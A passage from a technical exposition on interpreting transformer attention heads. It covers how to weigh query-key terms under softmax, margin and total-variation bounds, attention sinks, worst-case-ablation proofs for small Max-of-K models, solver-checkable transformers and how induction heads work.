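Relative attention is the average of the $n-1$ score differences, so anything equal at all positions drops out, as it does in softmax. It is linear in the scores, so the contributions of the query-key terms add up to it. For position 1 in the worked example it is 5.25, with 5.75 from $a$ with $c$, 0.25 from $a$ with $d$, 0 from $b$ with $c$ and −0.75 from $b$ with $d$. An analyst can get these numbers directly by subtracting the mean of the competing key-side vectors from $x_j$ and expanding as usual, as Franco and colleagues do in their work on singular vectors.

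A position's relative attention is always positive when its attention probability exceeds an equal share, $1/n$. A probability above $1/n$ means that $e^{s_{ij}}$ exceeds the average of the competitors' exponentials. That average is at least as large as the exponential of their average score, so $s_{ij}$ must exceed their average score. However, positive relative attention does not guarantee a probability above $1/n$. If a position scores 1, one competitor scores 5 and ten others score 0, the position has a relative attention of 0.55 but a probability of only 0.017, which is below the equal share of $1/12$.

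The mean counts every competitor equally, but softmax gives the strongest ones the most weight. Suppose a hypothetical head has twelve permitted positions: a target, a strong competitor and ten others.

| | Target | Rival | Each of the others | Contribution to relative attention | Target's probability if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term $X$ | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2.73 | 0.959 |
| Term $Y$ | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.500 |
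| All other terms | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5.45 | 0.660 |
| **Score** | **6** | **2** | **−3** | **8.55** | |

With all terms included, the target's probability is 0.981. By relative attention, $X$ matters more than seven times as much as $Y$. But removing $Y$ halves the target's probability, while removing $X$ hardly changes it, because the ten positions whose scores $X$ lowers would get little probability even without $X$.

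The correct weights come from differentiating softmax. If each score changes by a small amount $\delta_k$, the probability at position $j$ changes by approximately

$$A_{ij}\Bigl(\delta_j-\sum_k A_{ik}\,\delta_k\Bigr).$$

Each competitor now counts in proportion to its attention probability. In the table, the rival receives 94% of the attention that doesn't go to the target, whereas relative attention gives it a weight of one eleventh. *DeltaTrace* (2026) derives an exact version for changes of any size. It replaces each probability with the logarithmic mean of its old and new values, $(p'-p)/(\log p'-\log p)$, then divides each mean by the sum of the means to get the weights.

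Franco and colleagues dropped relative attention from ACC++ because they concluded that it had introduced spurious components into earlier circuit traces. ACC++ instead scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect on the probability as the scores grow. The competitors are weighted equally at the start, as in relative attention, and by their actual attention probabilities at the end.

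### Suppressed competitors

Term $Y$ is zero at the target, so listing the terms in the target's own score would not show that $Y$ matters. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to another. They compute the terms at every position, but they had to look for the important negative ones by hand. ACC++ partly automates this search because it credits a candidate with raising the target's probability when the candidate lowers a strong competitor's score.

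In the invented example of the indirect object task, "Mary" had a probability of 0.72 for the final "to", and the first "John" had a score of 2. Suppose that score includes a term of −3. Without that term, the first "John" would score 5 and the probability on "Mary" would fall to 0.25, even though the score for "Mary" stayed the same. The four earlier heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small seem to work this way.

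Kamath and colleagues found negative terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, the pairing of "yellow" query features with "banana" key features raised the score at "banana". In a second group, the same pairing lowered it. "Red" query features had the opposite effect in both groups. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

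However, a minus sign alone doesn't show that a term suppresses anything. A term with values of −1, −4 and −4 at three positions has the same contrasts as one with values of 3, 0 and 0, so lowering the scores of positions 2 and 3 equally has the same effect after softmax as raising the score of position 1 by that amount. A term with values of 0, −3 and 0 lowers position 2 relative to both of the others and leaves the odds between positions 1 and 3 unchanged.

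## When one term is enough to fix the attention probabilities

An analyst who says that one query-key term explains a head's attention may mean that the term has the largest magnitude, has the largest contrast, is sufficient, or is necessary. A term is sufficient if its values alone give nearly the same attention probabilities as the full score. It is necessary if removing it changes the probabilities a lot. Kamath and colleagues list a score's terms in order of magnitude, which by itself supports only the claim about magnitude. In the worked example, the term pairing $b$ with $c$ has the largest magnitude but fails the other three tests, while the smaller term pairing $a$ with $c$ passes all three.

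Contrast, sufficiency and necessity also do not always coincide. Each row below describes an invented head with ten permitted positions. For each term, the contrast between the target position and another position is the same for all nine others.

| Contrasts of the terms | Target's probability | Using only the first term | Without the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.100 |
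| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.978 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 6, 6 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| 6, 4, −4 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.100 |

In the second head, the term with the largest contrast isn't enough. In the third, either term is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. In the fourth, the first term is enough only because the other two cancel. Removing only the term with a contrast of 4 would lower the target's probability to 0.451, so that term is necessary too.

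A sufficient term can be called dominant because an analyst can ignore the remainder, the sum of all the other terms. A dominant term differs from a dominant position, which is one that gets nearly all the attention. The second head has a dominant position but no dominant term. Now suppose that the only term that varies in a head with 100 positions is 8 at three names and 0 everywhere else. That term is dominant, but no position is, because each name gets a probability of only 0.33.

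### How large the margin must be

Let $t_k$ be the value of the term under study at key position $k$, and $u_k$ the remainder there, so that $s_{ik}=t_k+u_k$. Suppose the term favours the target $j$ over each of the other $n-1$ permitted positions by at least $m$, and the remainder favours any other position over $j$ by at most $r$. The target's score then exceeds every other score by at least $m-r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_{ij}}$ gives

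$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne j}e^{-(s_{ij}-s_{ik})}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-(m-r)}}.$$

In the worked example, the term pairing $a$ with $c$ is 6.0 higher at position 1 than at position 2 and 5.5 higher than at position 3, so $m=5.5$. The sum of the other terms is 1.0 higher at position 2 than at position 1 and equal at positions 1 and 3, so $r=1.0$. With $n=3$, the bound is $1/(1+2e^{-4.5})=0.978$. The actual probability is 0.989. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest margin, at position 3, with the largest opposing difference, at position 2.

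Solving for the net margin shows what a target needs in order to reach a probability $p$:

$$m-r\;\ge\;\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Permitted positions | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

With ten times as many positions, the score gap needed for the same probability grows by about 2.3. Raising the probability from 95% to 99% requires another 1.7, whatever the number of positions. Above that, the head is saturated, so changes in the scores hardly change the probability.

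Saturation makes it easier to show that one term is enough. If the target gets at least 0.978 of the attention both from the term alone and from the full score, the two distributions can place at most 0.022 of the attention differently.

### Dropping the remainder when attention is spread out

The margin bound says little about a head that divides its attention among several positions. For such a head, the relevant quantity is the range of the remainder, $R=\max_k u_k-\min_k u_k$. Let $B_{ij}$ be the attention probability that the term gives by itself. Then

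$$\frac{A_{ij}}{B_{ij}}=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k B_{ik}\,e^{u_k}}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the exponentials $e^{u_k}$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Adding the remainder back therefore multiplies or divides each probability by at most $e^R$.

Total variation distance measures the change across all positions at once. It is the largest amount by which the combined probability of any group of positions can change. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, bound it using the Hilbert metric, which for two probability distributions is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities minus the logarithm of the smallest. For $A$ and $B$ that number is exactly $R$, and the bound becomes

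$$\text{total variation distance}\;\le\;\tanh(R/4).$$

Cohen and Fausti's version has an extra factor of 2 because they define the distance as twice this amount. The limit is 0.025 for a range of 0.1, 0.245 for a range of 1 and 0.46 for a range of 2. They show that some distributions reach this limit. With $R=1$, for example, a remainder can change the probabilities of two positions from 0.378 and 0.622 to 0.622 and 0.378, so that the head gives more weight to the first position instead of the second.

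The remainder in the worked example is 8.0, 9.0 and 8.0 at the three positions. The limit on the distance depends only on the remainder's range, which is 1.0, so the limit is 0.245. The actual distance is only 0.004 because the head is close to saturation. A lemma in Cohen and Fausti's proof uses the starting probabilities to lower the limit to 0.011. The change in individual probabilities comes much closer to its limit. The remainder raises the probability of position 2 from 0.0025 to 0.0067, a factor of 2.7. Dropping a remainder can therefore have little effect on the target's probability but still give the wrong competitor in second place.

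### Many small terms

A remainder can matter even when each of its terms is negligible. Suppose a head has 10,000 small terms that vary independently of each other across key positions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A difference of 0.05 in one term changes the odds between two positions by about 5%. But the variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.05=5$, and a difference of 5 changes the odds by a factor of 148. A layer-10 head in GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 terms.

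The standard deviation of the sum depends heavily on the independence assumption. It would be about 50 if every pair of these terms had a correlation of just 0.01, and it could be almost zero if the terms tended to cancel. An analyst who discards every term below some cutoff therefore can't tell how much has been lost without adding up the discarded terms. On any one prompt, that sum is easy to compute by subtracting the kept terms from the full score.

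Guarantees are harder to prove for prompts nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy guarantees for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Where they couldn't explain how errors in different components combined, they had to assume the most damaging combination, so errors that were small in practice could make the guarantee worthless.

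### Superposition and near-argmax attention

One likely source of small terms is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap slightly, so a head that responds to one pair of features also responds a little to unrelated pairs. Theoretical work on computation in superposition builds a QK matrix by adding a rank-one piece for each pair the head should match, then compressing the sum to the rank the head allows. If a matching pair scores 1 and the feature directions are random, the noise from $N$ unrelated pairs is about $\sqrt{N/(d_{\text{resid}}\,d_{\text{head}})}$, where $d_{\text{resid}}$ is the width of the residual stream. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the head can check for up to $d_{\text{resid}}\times d_{\text{head}}$ pairs. In GPT-2 small that is about 49,000 pairs, although the matrix has rank at most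 64.

How much of this noise the head can tolerate depends on what the scores are for. If the weights make all scores much larger, softmax behaves almost like argmax, which selects the highest score even when the next one is close. A head that only has to find the best match can therefore tolerate errors of up to half the gap between a match and a non-match.

Even two-entry queries and keys would be enough to find repeats of any token in a vocabulary of 50,000. The head could place the tokens evenly around a circle, so that the dot product is highest when the query token and key token are the same. However, a matching token would outscore its neighbours on the circle by only about 8 billionths, and the scores would have to be multiplied by 1.3 billion to raise that margin to 10. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves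 that the spread of a head's scores is limited by the largest singular values of its query and key weights and the lengths of its input vectors. Normalization restricts those lengths, so most of the 1.3 billion factor would have to come from the weights. The circle also works only because each position holds exactly one token. When several features can be present at a position, their interference adds up.

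Scaling up the scores to suppress non-matches also amplifies errors between keys that match equally well. Suppose two such keys should both score 1, but errors make the scores 1.1 and 0.9. If the head multiplies its scores by 20, the difference grows from 0.2 to 4, and the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02 instead of an even split.

Tolerating errors increases the number of pairs a head can check by at most a logarithmic factor, since the worst error among many must still stay below the gap. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyses an idealised layer in which each of $M$ items has one correct target. If the layer applies a threshold to the highest score from any of its heads, the total key length it needs grows as $M\log M/d_{\text{model}}$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the input vectors. The paper's construction for softmax uses a total key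 length with a second factor of $\log M$, because the target must also outweigh all the distractors combined.

A simple version of his construction shows why. Each target has a random key of 64 entries, all +1 or −1, and the query is the target's own key. After division by 8, the target scores 8, while the other keys score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 keys, the highest of the other scores is typically about 3.2, so argmax would easily select the target. Softmax gives the target a probability of only about 0.64, because the other 999 exponentials add up to more than half of the target's.

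### Near-ties in trained models

Some trained heads have much smaller margins than near-argmax attention requires. *ZenMargin* (2026) studied retrieval heads in two models with about 3 billion parameters while they looked up facts in texts of 8,000 to 31,000 tokens. Among heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the correct passage, 75% to 88% in Qwen2.5-3B and 80% to 83% in Nanbeige4.2-3B had a margin of less than 1 between that passage and a distractor. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, the median margin was negative.

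The same work also shows the effect of a random remainder, because it computes attention with 4-bit numbers, which adds rounding errors to the scores. The errors were typically 1.04 to 1.23, larger than most of the margins, and at 31,000 tokens they reduced the attention on the correct passage by 10% to 15%. If errors of that size are roughly normal, they span a range of more than 8 across so many keys, and $\tanh(R/4)$ would allow a change of 0.96. Random errors evidently do far less damage than the worst case. A more precise format that cut the errors to about 0.1 preserved all of the attention on the passage.

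A small term can also decide the probabilities when a larger term leaves two positions nearly tied. Suppose a head has 100 positions, and one term raises the scores of both "Mary" and "John" by 10 over everything else, while another raises "Mary" alone by 3. "Mary" gets a probability of 0.95. The first term by itself gives each name 0.50, and the second by itself gives "Mary" only 0.17. The head attends to names because of the larger term, and favors "Mary" over "John" because of the smaller one. Neither term is dominant, but an analyst who compared the names only with ordinary words would probably conclude that the first one is.

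### Long contexts

A term that is dominant in a short text may not be dominant in a long one, because the number of competing positions grows while the term's margin may not. Veličković and colleagues prove that if all of a query's scores lie within a range $\delta$, no position among $n$ can get a probability above $e^{\delta}/n$. Their theorem covers every softmax head in a transformer whose input vectors come from a finite set. The scores of such a head stay within fixed limits, so it must eventually spread its attention out as the text gets longer.

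The length at which the score range $\delta$ forces the largest attention probability to be small varies widely between heads. They ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured $\delta$ for every head. The average was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With a range of 5.69 and 4,000 positions, no attention probability can exceed 0.07. The largest range in Gemma 2B, 14.78, would still allow a probability of 0.998 at that length, and wouldn't force the maximum below one half until about 2.6 million positions.

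*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls this flattening "attention fading" and proposes replacing softmax with a version that first multiplies the scores by $s\ln n$, where $s$ is a tuned constant. If the target leads every competitor by at least $g$ before this scaling, the competitors' combined weight relative to the target's is at most $(n-1)\,n^{-sg}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows if $sg$ is greater than 1. The scaling makes a fixed net margin grow with length, but it multiplies every query-key term equally, so it can't make a term decisive if the remainder outweighs it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead uses a function that can give irrelevant positions a probability of exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also considers scoring whole documents first and keeping only a shortlist, which reduces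 $n$ itself.

Theorists disagree about how fast the scores should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds a critical factor of $\log n$ in a simplified model, where all tokens collapse towards a single direction if the scaling is weaker and stop interacting if it is stronger. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that other theories give $\sqrt{\log n}$, and derives the factor from how closely the nearest keys match the query rather than from the context as a whole. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) attributes these differences to different assumptions about how many competing scores lie within each distance of the highest score.

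The count of competitors also explains why the margin bound can be far too low. Suppose 100,000 positions include a target, ten competitors that trail it by 6, and 99,989 that trail it by 20. The bound treats every competitor as trailing by 6 and guarantees a probability of only 0.004. The actual probability is 0.976, because the distant competitors together have less than a hundredth of the weight of the ten close ones.

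### The first position as a standing competitor

One close competitor, the attention sink at the first position, is present in almost every text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) found that the first position received an average of 46.7% of the attention across the layers of one model, and 83% in one layer. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) found that 93.7% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.5% in Mistral-7B gave the first position a probability above 0.3. Those results came from texts of at most 64 tokens, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the proportion of such heads tends to fall as texts get longer.

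Explanations for the sink differ. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that it keeps a model from mixing too much information between positions. Peng and colleagues describe it as a way to switch a head off, since the first position carries little content for the head to copy. If so, a head that can switch off another way shouldn't need a sink. Qiu and colleagues trained models with a gate that can shrink a head's output almost to zero, and the first position's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce this drop in models with about a million parameters, so the gate's effect may depend on scale.

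Models also differ in which terms produce the sink. In GPT-2 small, the sink depends on the first position vector rather than the token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the first token's embedding but kept its position vector, the average attention to the first position fell by only 0.002. In Mistral-7B, the sink depends on the beginning-of-text token. When Peng and colleagues left that token out, the proportion of heads with a sink dropped from 87.5% to 1.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving it out lowered the proportion only to 89.4%, with nearly all of the change in the first two layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the beginning-of-text token with the token at position 16 in Llama-2-7B. A sink appeared at position 16, but the first position also kept its sink.

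A sink can make the margin bound almost useless. Take an invented head with 1,000 positions, in which a matching term raises the target by 12 over every other position and a bias term raises the first position by 8. Then $m=12$ and $r=8$, and the bound is only 0.05, because it treats all 999 competitors as if they were as strong as the sink. Giving the sink its own entry in the sum yields

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}+998\,e^{-12}}=0.976.$$

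If the matching term were only 7, the target would get a probability of 0.22 and the sink at the first position would get 0.59, even though the term would still be 7 higher for the target than for each of the 998 ordinary positions. Leaving out the first position and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 would give the target 0.52 and keep the odds between the remaining positions unchanged.

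## A small trained model where one term dominates

For their main accuracy guarantees in 2024, Gross and colleagues used models with only 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. The models are transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, normalization or biases. Their residual stream, query and key vectors each have 32 entries. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 0.9992.

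### Splitting the score by token and position

The model outputs its answer at the last position, so only that position's query matters. The last position can attend to all four numbers. As in GPT-2's first layer, the vector at each position is a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$.

Gross and colleagues leave the query side whole, because the query's position never changes. On the key side, they move the average position embedding $\bar p$ into the token part. If $t_j$ is the number at position $j$, the score is

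$$s_j=\underbrace{\frac{x^\top W_{QK}\,(e_{t_j}+\bar p)}{\sqrt{32}}}_{\text{token term}}+\underbrace{\frac{x^\top W_{QK}\,(p_j-\bar p)}{\sqrt{32}}}_{\text{position term}},\qquad x=e_{t_4}+p_4.$$

Moving $\bar p$ out of the position term does not change the attention probabilities. If it stayed there, the term could look large even though most of it would cancel in softmax.

No layer changes the vectors before they reach the head, so the token term depends only on the numbers at the last position and the key position. All its possible values fit in a 64-by-64 table, which an analyst can compute from the weights without running the model.

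### A token term of nearly rank one

Gross and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to this table before dividing it by $\sqrt{32}$. Averaged over the 151 models, the first singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13. The table is therefore very close to a single query-side direction multiplied by a single key-side direction.

The query-side direction is almost constant, with every entry near 1/8, so the number at the last position hardly matters. The key-side direction rises steadily with the number. After scaling, increasing the key number by one raises the score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies that key's weight in softmax by about 3.4. The head therefore attends more to larger numbers whatever the query token is, much as it would with a query bias. These models have no biases, but every query contains the same position embedding $p_4$, which can have the same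 effect.

The score therefore varies by about 78 between keys 0 and 63. The rest of the token table, beyond the first pair of directions, can change the difference between two keys' scores by at most about 3.3, a limit that follows from the second singular value. The entries of the position term have an average size of only 0.31. Setting the position term to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

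### Dominance without one-hot attention

The dominant term often spreads attention over several numbers. With the list 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 scores 1.24 higher than each 9, so its attention probability is

$$\frac{e^{1.24}}{e^{1.24}+3}\approx 0.53.$$

With 10, 8, 8, 8, the attention probability on 10 would be 0.80, and with 10, 7, 7, 7 it would be 0.93. Two copies of the largest number would get equal attention.

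The model can still answer correctly with only 53% of the attention on 10 because the head copies what it attends to. Attending fully to a number raises that number's output score above the others by about 22 on average. If the copying is equally strong for 9 and 10, a split of 53% to 47% leaves 10 ahead by about 1.5. Copying works less well for numbers below about 7, but a list nearly always contains a larger number.

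A close list like this one also shows how little we can learn about attention from the accuracy test. Suppose the position term were −0.31 at the 10 and +0.31 at each 9. The attention on the 10 would fall from 53% to 38%, and the model might well answer 9. But only 252 of the 16.8 million lists consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it, so errors on all of them would barely change the average accuracy. Zeroing the position term shows that the models don't need it for the task, but doesn't show that it never changes where the head attends.

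### Worst-case ablation

Zero ablation tries one replacement value. To prove that a term is negligible, Gross and colleagues use worst-case ablation, which they call pessimal ablation. They replace whatever they haven't explained with the most damaging values from a range that includes every value real inputs can produce. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the real values. If it doesn't, they count the list as an error, even though the model may get it right, so the accuracy they calculate is a guaranteed minimum.

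Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often ordinary ablation and a worst-case test disagree in image classifiers. They first found circuits, subsets of a network's components that kept its outputs nearly unchanged when the other components were set to zero or to their averages. They then checked these circuits against every value the removed components could take over a continuous range of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the replacement value. Circuits built to pass the check were about the same size, but each took between three minutes and an hour and a half to find, compared with a fraction of a second for the original circuits.

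For the number models, the simplest proof is to run all 16.8 million lists, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use their explanation of the model. One is called "cubic" because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies on a theorem that the model gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the position term, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the numbers before the last one come in the most damaging order. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953 with about four million times fewer operations than running every list.

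The same method works on longer lists. For models trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and each proof took less than two minutes. Running the model on every list of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker guarantees

A "sub-cubic" proof must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by treating all numbers well below the largest as a group, which the dominant term makes possible. In the model they studied most closely, full attention to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 ahead in output score. Full attention to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43, but a number one below the largest gets only about a third as much attention as the largest, which cuts the 43 to about 13. The figure falls to 1.1 for a number three below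 the largest and 0.3 for a number four below. The exact effect of a smaller number therefore matters only when that number is close to the largest. Counting the lists with close runners-up as errors marks about 6.9% of all lists as wrong.

The sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.702. Much of the additional loss comes from finding the worst case of each part of the model separately. Suppose one quantity is 5 for token A and −5 for token B, while another is −5 for A and 5 for B. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10, as if the token were both A and B. To reduce this, the researchers move the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 0.349.

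| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank token term, best error bound | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Low-rank token term, cheaper error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |
| Low-rank token term, error bound from singular values | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 |

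In the last three rows, a few strong directions and a limit on the error replace the full token table. With the best limit, the guarantee falls only from 0.702 to 0.675, so most of the gap between 0.675 and the true accuracy has other causes, including the worst-case treatment of the value and output weights. With the limit based on singular values, the guarantee falls to 0.284, although the model and the explanation of its attention are the same. Models whose token table was closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees.

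### Why small errors compound

The token table is a product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the key-side embeddings. Gross and colleagues separated the strongest directions from the rest of each matrix and kept their contribution exactly. The remainders looked like noise. They then asked how much the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two keys' scores. The table gives their answers for one model, divided by $\sqrt{32}$ to make them comparable with attention scores.

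| How they bounded the error | Largest change in a score difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and measure | 0.33 |
| Add up the largest difference along each internal direction | 1.0 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 1.9 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 7.6 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 483 |

Consecutive numbers differ in score by about 1.2 in this model, so an error of 0.33 can't reverse their order. An error of 7.6 could reverse the order of numbers up to six apart. An error of 483 is several times the whole range of the scores, so we can't prove anything about where the head attends if we have to allow for an error that large.

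The bound of 7.6 is too high because it assumes that the direction each leftover matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. Two random directions in 32 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.18. The largest singular values of the four leftovers are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the actual product's largest singular value is 7.6 before scaling, about a quarter of that. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, takes less computation but gives a looser bound. It counts the strength in all directions as if it were concentrated in one, and this overestimate multiplies across the four matrices.

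In a model this small, an analyst can multiply the matrices directly. That doesn't work in a deep network, where softmax and MLPs come between them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that worst-case limits passed through a language model's attention layers and MLPs often become too loose to be useful. They instead verified individual layers of GPT-2 and other models, using input ranges estimated from examples. Joining these results into a proof about a whole model would require the range assumed for each layer to contain everything the previous layer can produce. At one GPT-2 layer, their range was about five times too small.

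Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't compound, and suggest estimating typical errors instead of proving worst-case limits. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method of this kind for networks with random weights, but lists trained networks as an open problem. A separate obstacle is that someone must write a new proof by hand for every model and task. To address this, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from learned features, with an error term for features that affect the same MLP neuron at once.

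### Changing the model so that a solver can check it

A solver is a program that either proves that no input in a given set violates a claim or returns an input that does. Ordinary transformers are hard for solvers because softmax contains exponentials, normalization contains square roots and division, and each attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changed all three in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

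Sparsemax, the replacement for softmax, subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the results sum to 1. If one score leads all the others by at least 1, its position gets a probability of exactly 1. With the scores of the number models, sparsemax would give all of the attention to the 10 in the list 10, 9, 9, 9, instead of 53%. A small remainder would not change these probabilities as long as the lead stayed above 1, whereas under softmax any nonzero contrast changes them.

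Somani also removed all 25 normalization layers by training the model further, which raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087, and used a piecewise-linear MLP activation. A solver could then check circuits with learned queries and keys in a model with about 8,000 parameters. At GPT-2 scale, the products of queries and keys made the formulas too large, so Somani replaced the learned scoring in selected heads with short, fixed programs that choose positions using only token identities and positions. These heads have no query-key terms, but they keep their value and output weights, which Somani retrained with the rest of the model frozen.

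The final circuit predicts whether a closing quotation mark is single or double. It consists of the embedding, the first MLP and one program head. Somani verified in 67 seconds that the circuit's prediction matches a simple reference rule on each of 1,280 prompts, and would still match if every entry of the final residual stream changed by up to 0.01. Each of the circuit's three connections is necessary for half of the prompts.

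In an earlier search that didn't replace any heads, the best small circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, but a single error rules out an exact guarantee. On a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right used all 144 heads.

Gross and colleagues had to limit the effect of small terms remaining in the trained model. Somani's circuit has no such terms, but the proof applies only to the altered model and the 1,280 prompts, and the solver found an input outside that set on which the circuit fails. The circuit also does not show how the model chose quotation marks before Somani inserted the programs. When Somani removed the two heads the programs were meant to replace, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

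## Terms grouped by the earlier layer that wrote them

The outputs of earlier heads and MLPs are the most convenient parts to start with because the model already computes them, they add up to the head's input without reconstruction error, and an analyst can ablate each one. The best-known explanation built on them is of the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in models with two attention layers. In the simplest version of this explanation, a single query-key term determines where the head attends.

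### How an induction head works

An induction head continues repeated text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has already mentioned Mr. Dursley and has now reached "Mrs. Durs", the sensible next token is "ley".

The process takes two layers. In the first, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds what it copies to the residual stream. The vector at "ley" then contains the information that the previous token was "urs", as well as its own embedding. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "urs" forms its query from the current token and its keys from the previous-token information at each position. The query matches the key at "ley", so the head attends there and copies "ley" into the prediction. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the first position and copies very little.

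One layer isn't enough, because without the previous-token head the key at "ley" would contain no information about the token before it. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of different depths. The one-layer models never learned to use repetition, while the deeper ones learned to do so abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

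Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's keys. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output contributes to the later head's queries.

### The term this explanation predicts

On the query side the relevant part is the current token's embedding, $e_i$. On the key side it is the output of the previous-token head. If that head attends entirely to the position before $j$, the term is

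$$t(j)=\frac{e_i^\top\,W_{QK}\,W_O^{\text{prev}}W_V^{\text{prev}}\,e_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $W_O^{\text{prev}}$ and $W_V^{\text{prev}}$ are the previous-token head's own weights. At "ley", both $e_i$ and $e_{j-1}$ are the embedding of "urs". If the matrices between them give high values to identical tokens and low values to different ones, the term is high at "ley" and low elsewhere. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, this is one of the 169 terms in the table.

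The 2021 framework writes the term as $\mathrm{Id}\otimes A^{h_{-1}}\otimes W$. The first factor is the identity because the query-side information stays at its own position. The second is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves key-side information forward by one position. $W$ is a table of match scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues found that $W$ has mostly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads, a sign that tokens tend to match themselves, though they caution that eigenvalues are an imperfect summary.

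A model could also find "ley" through Q-composition. A first-layer head at the second "urs" would attend to the first "urs" and copy its position. The later head would then query for the position after that one. The walkthrough *Induction heads* notes that models seem to learn this method less easily, because it involves moving a position between tokens and doing arithmetic on it.

Elhage and colleagues expected some induction heads to be more complicated than the one-term version. Their original diagram showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads because a software bug had hidden other connections. In the corrected diagram, two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This would allow another term that compares the token before the query with the token two places before the key.

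### Testing the explanation with causal scrubbing

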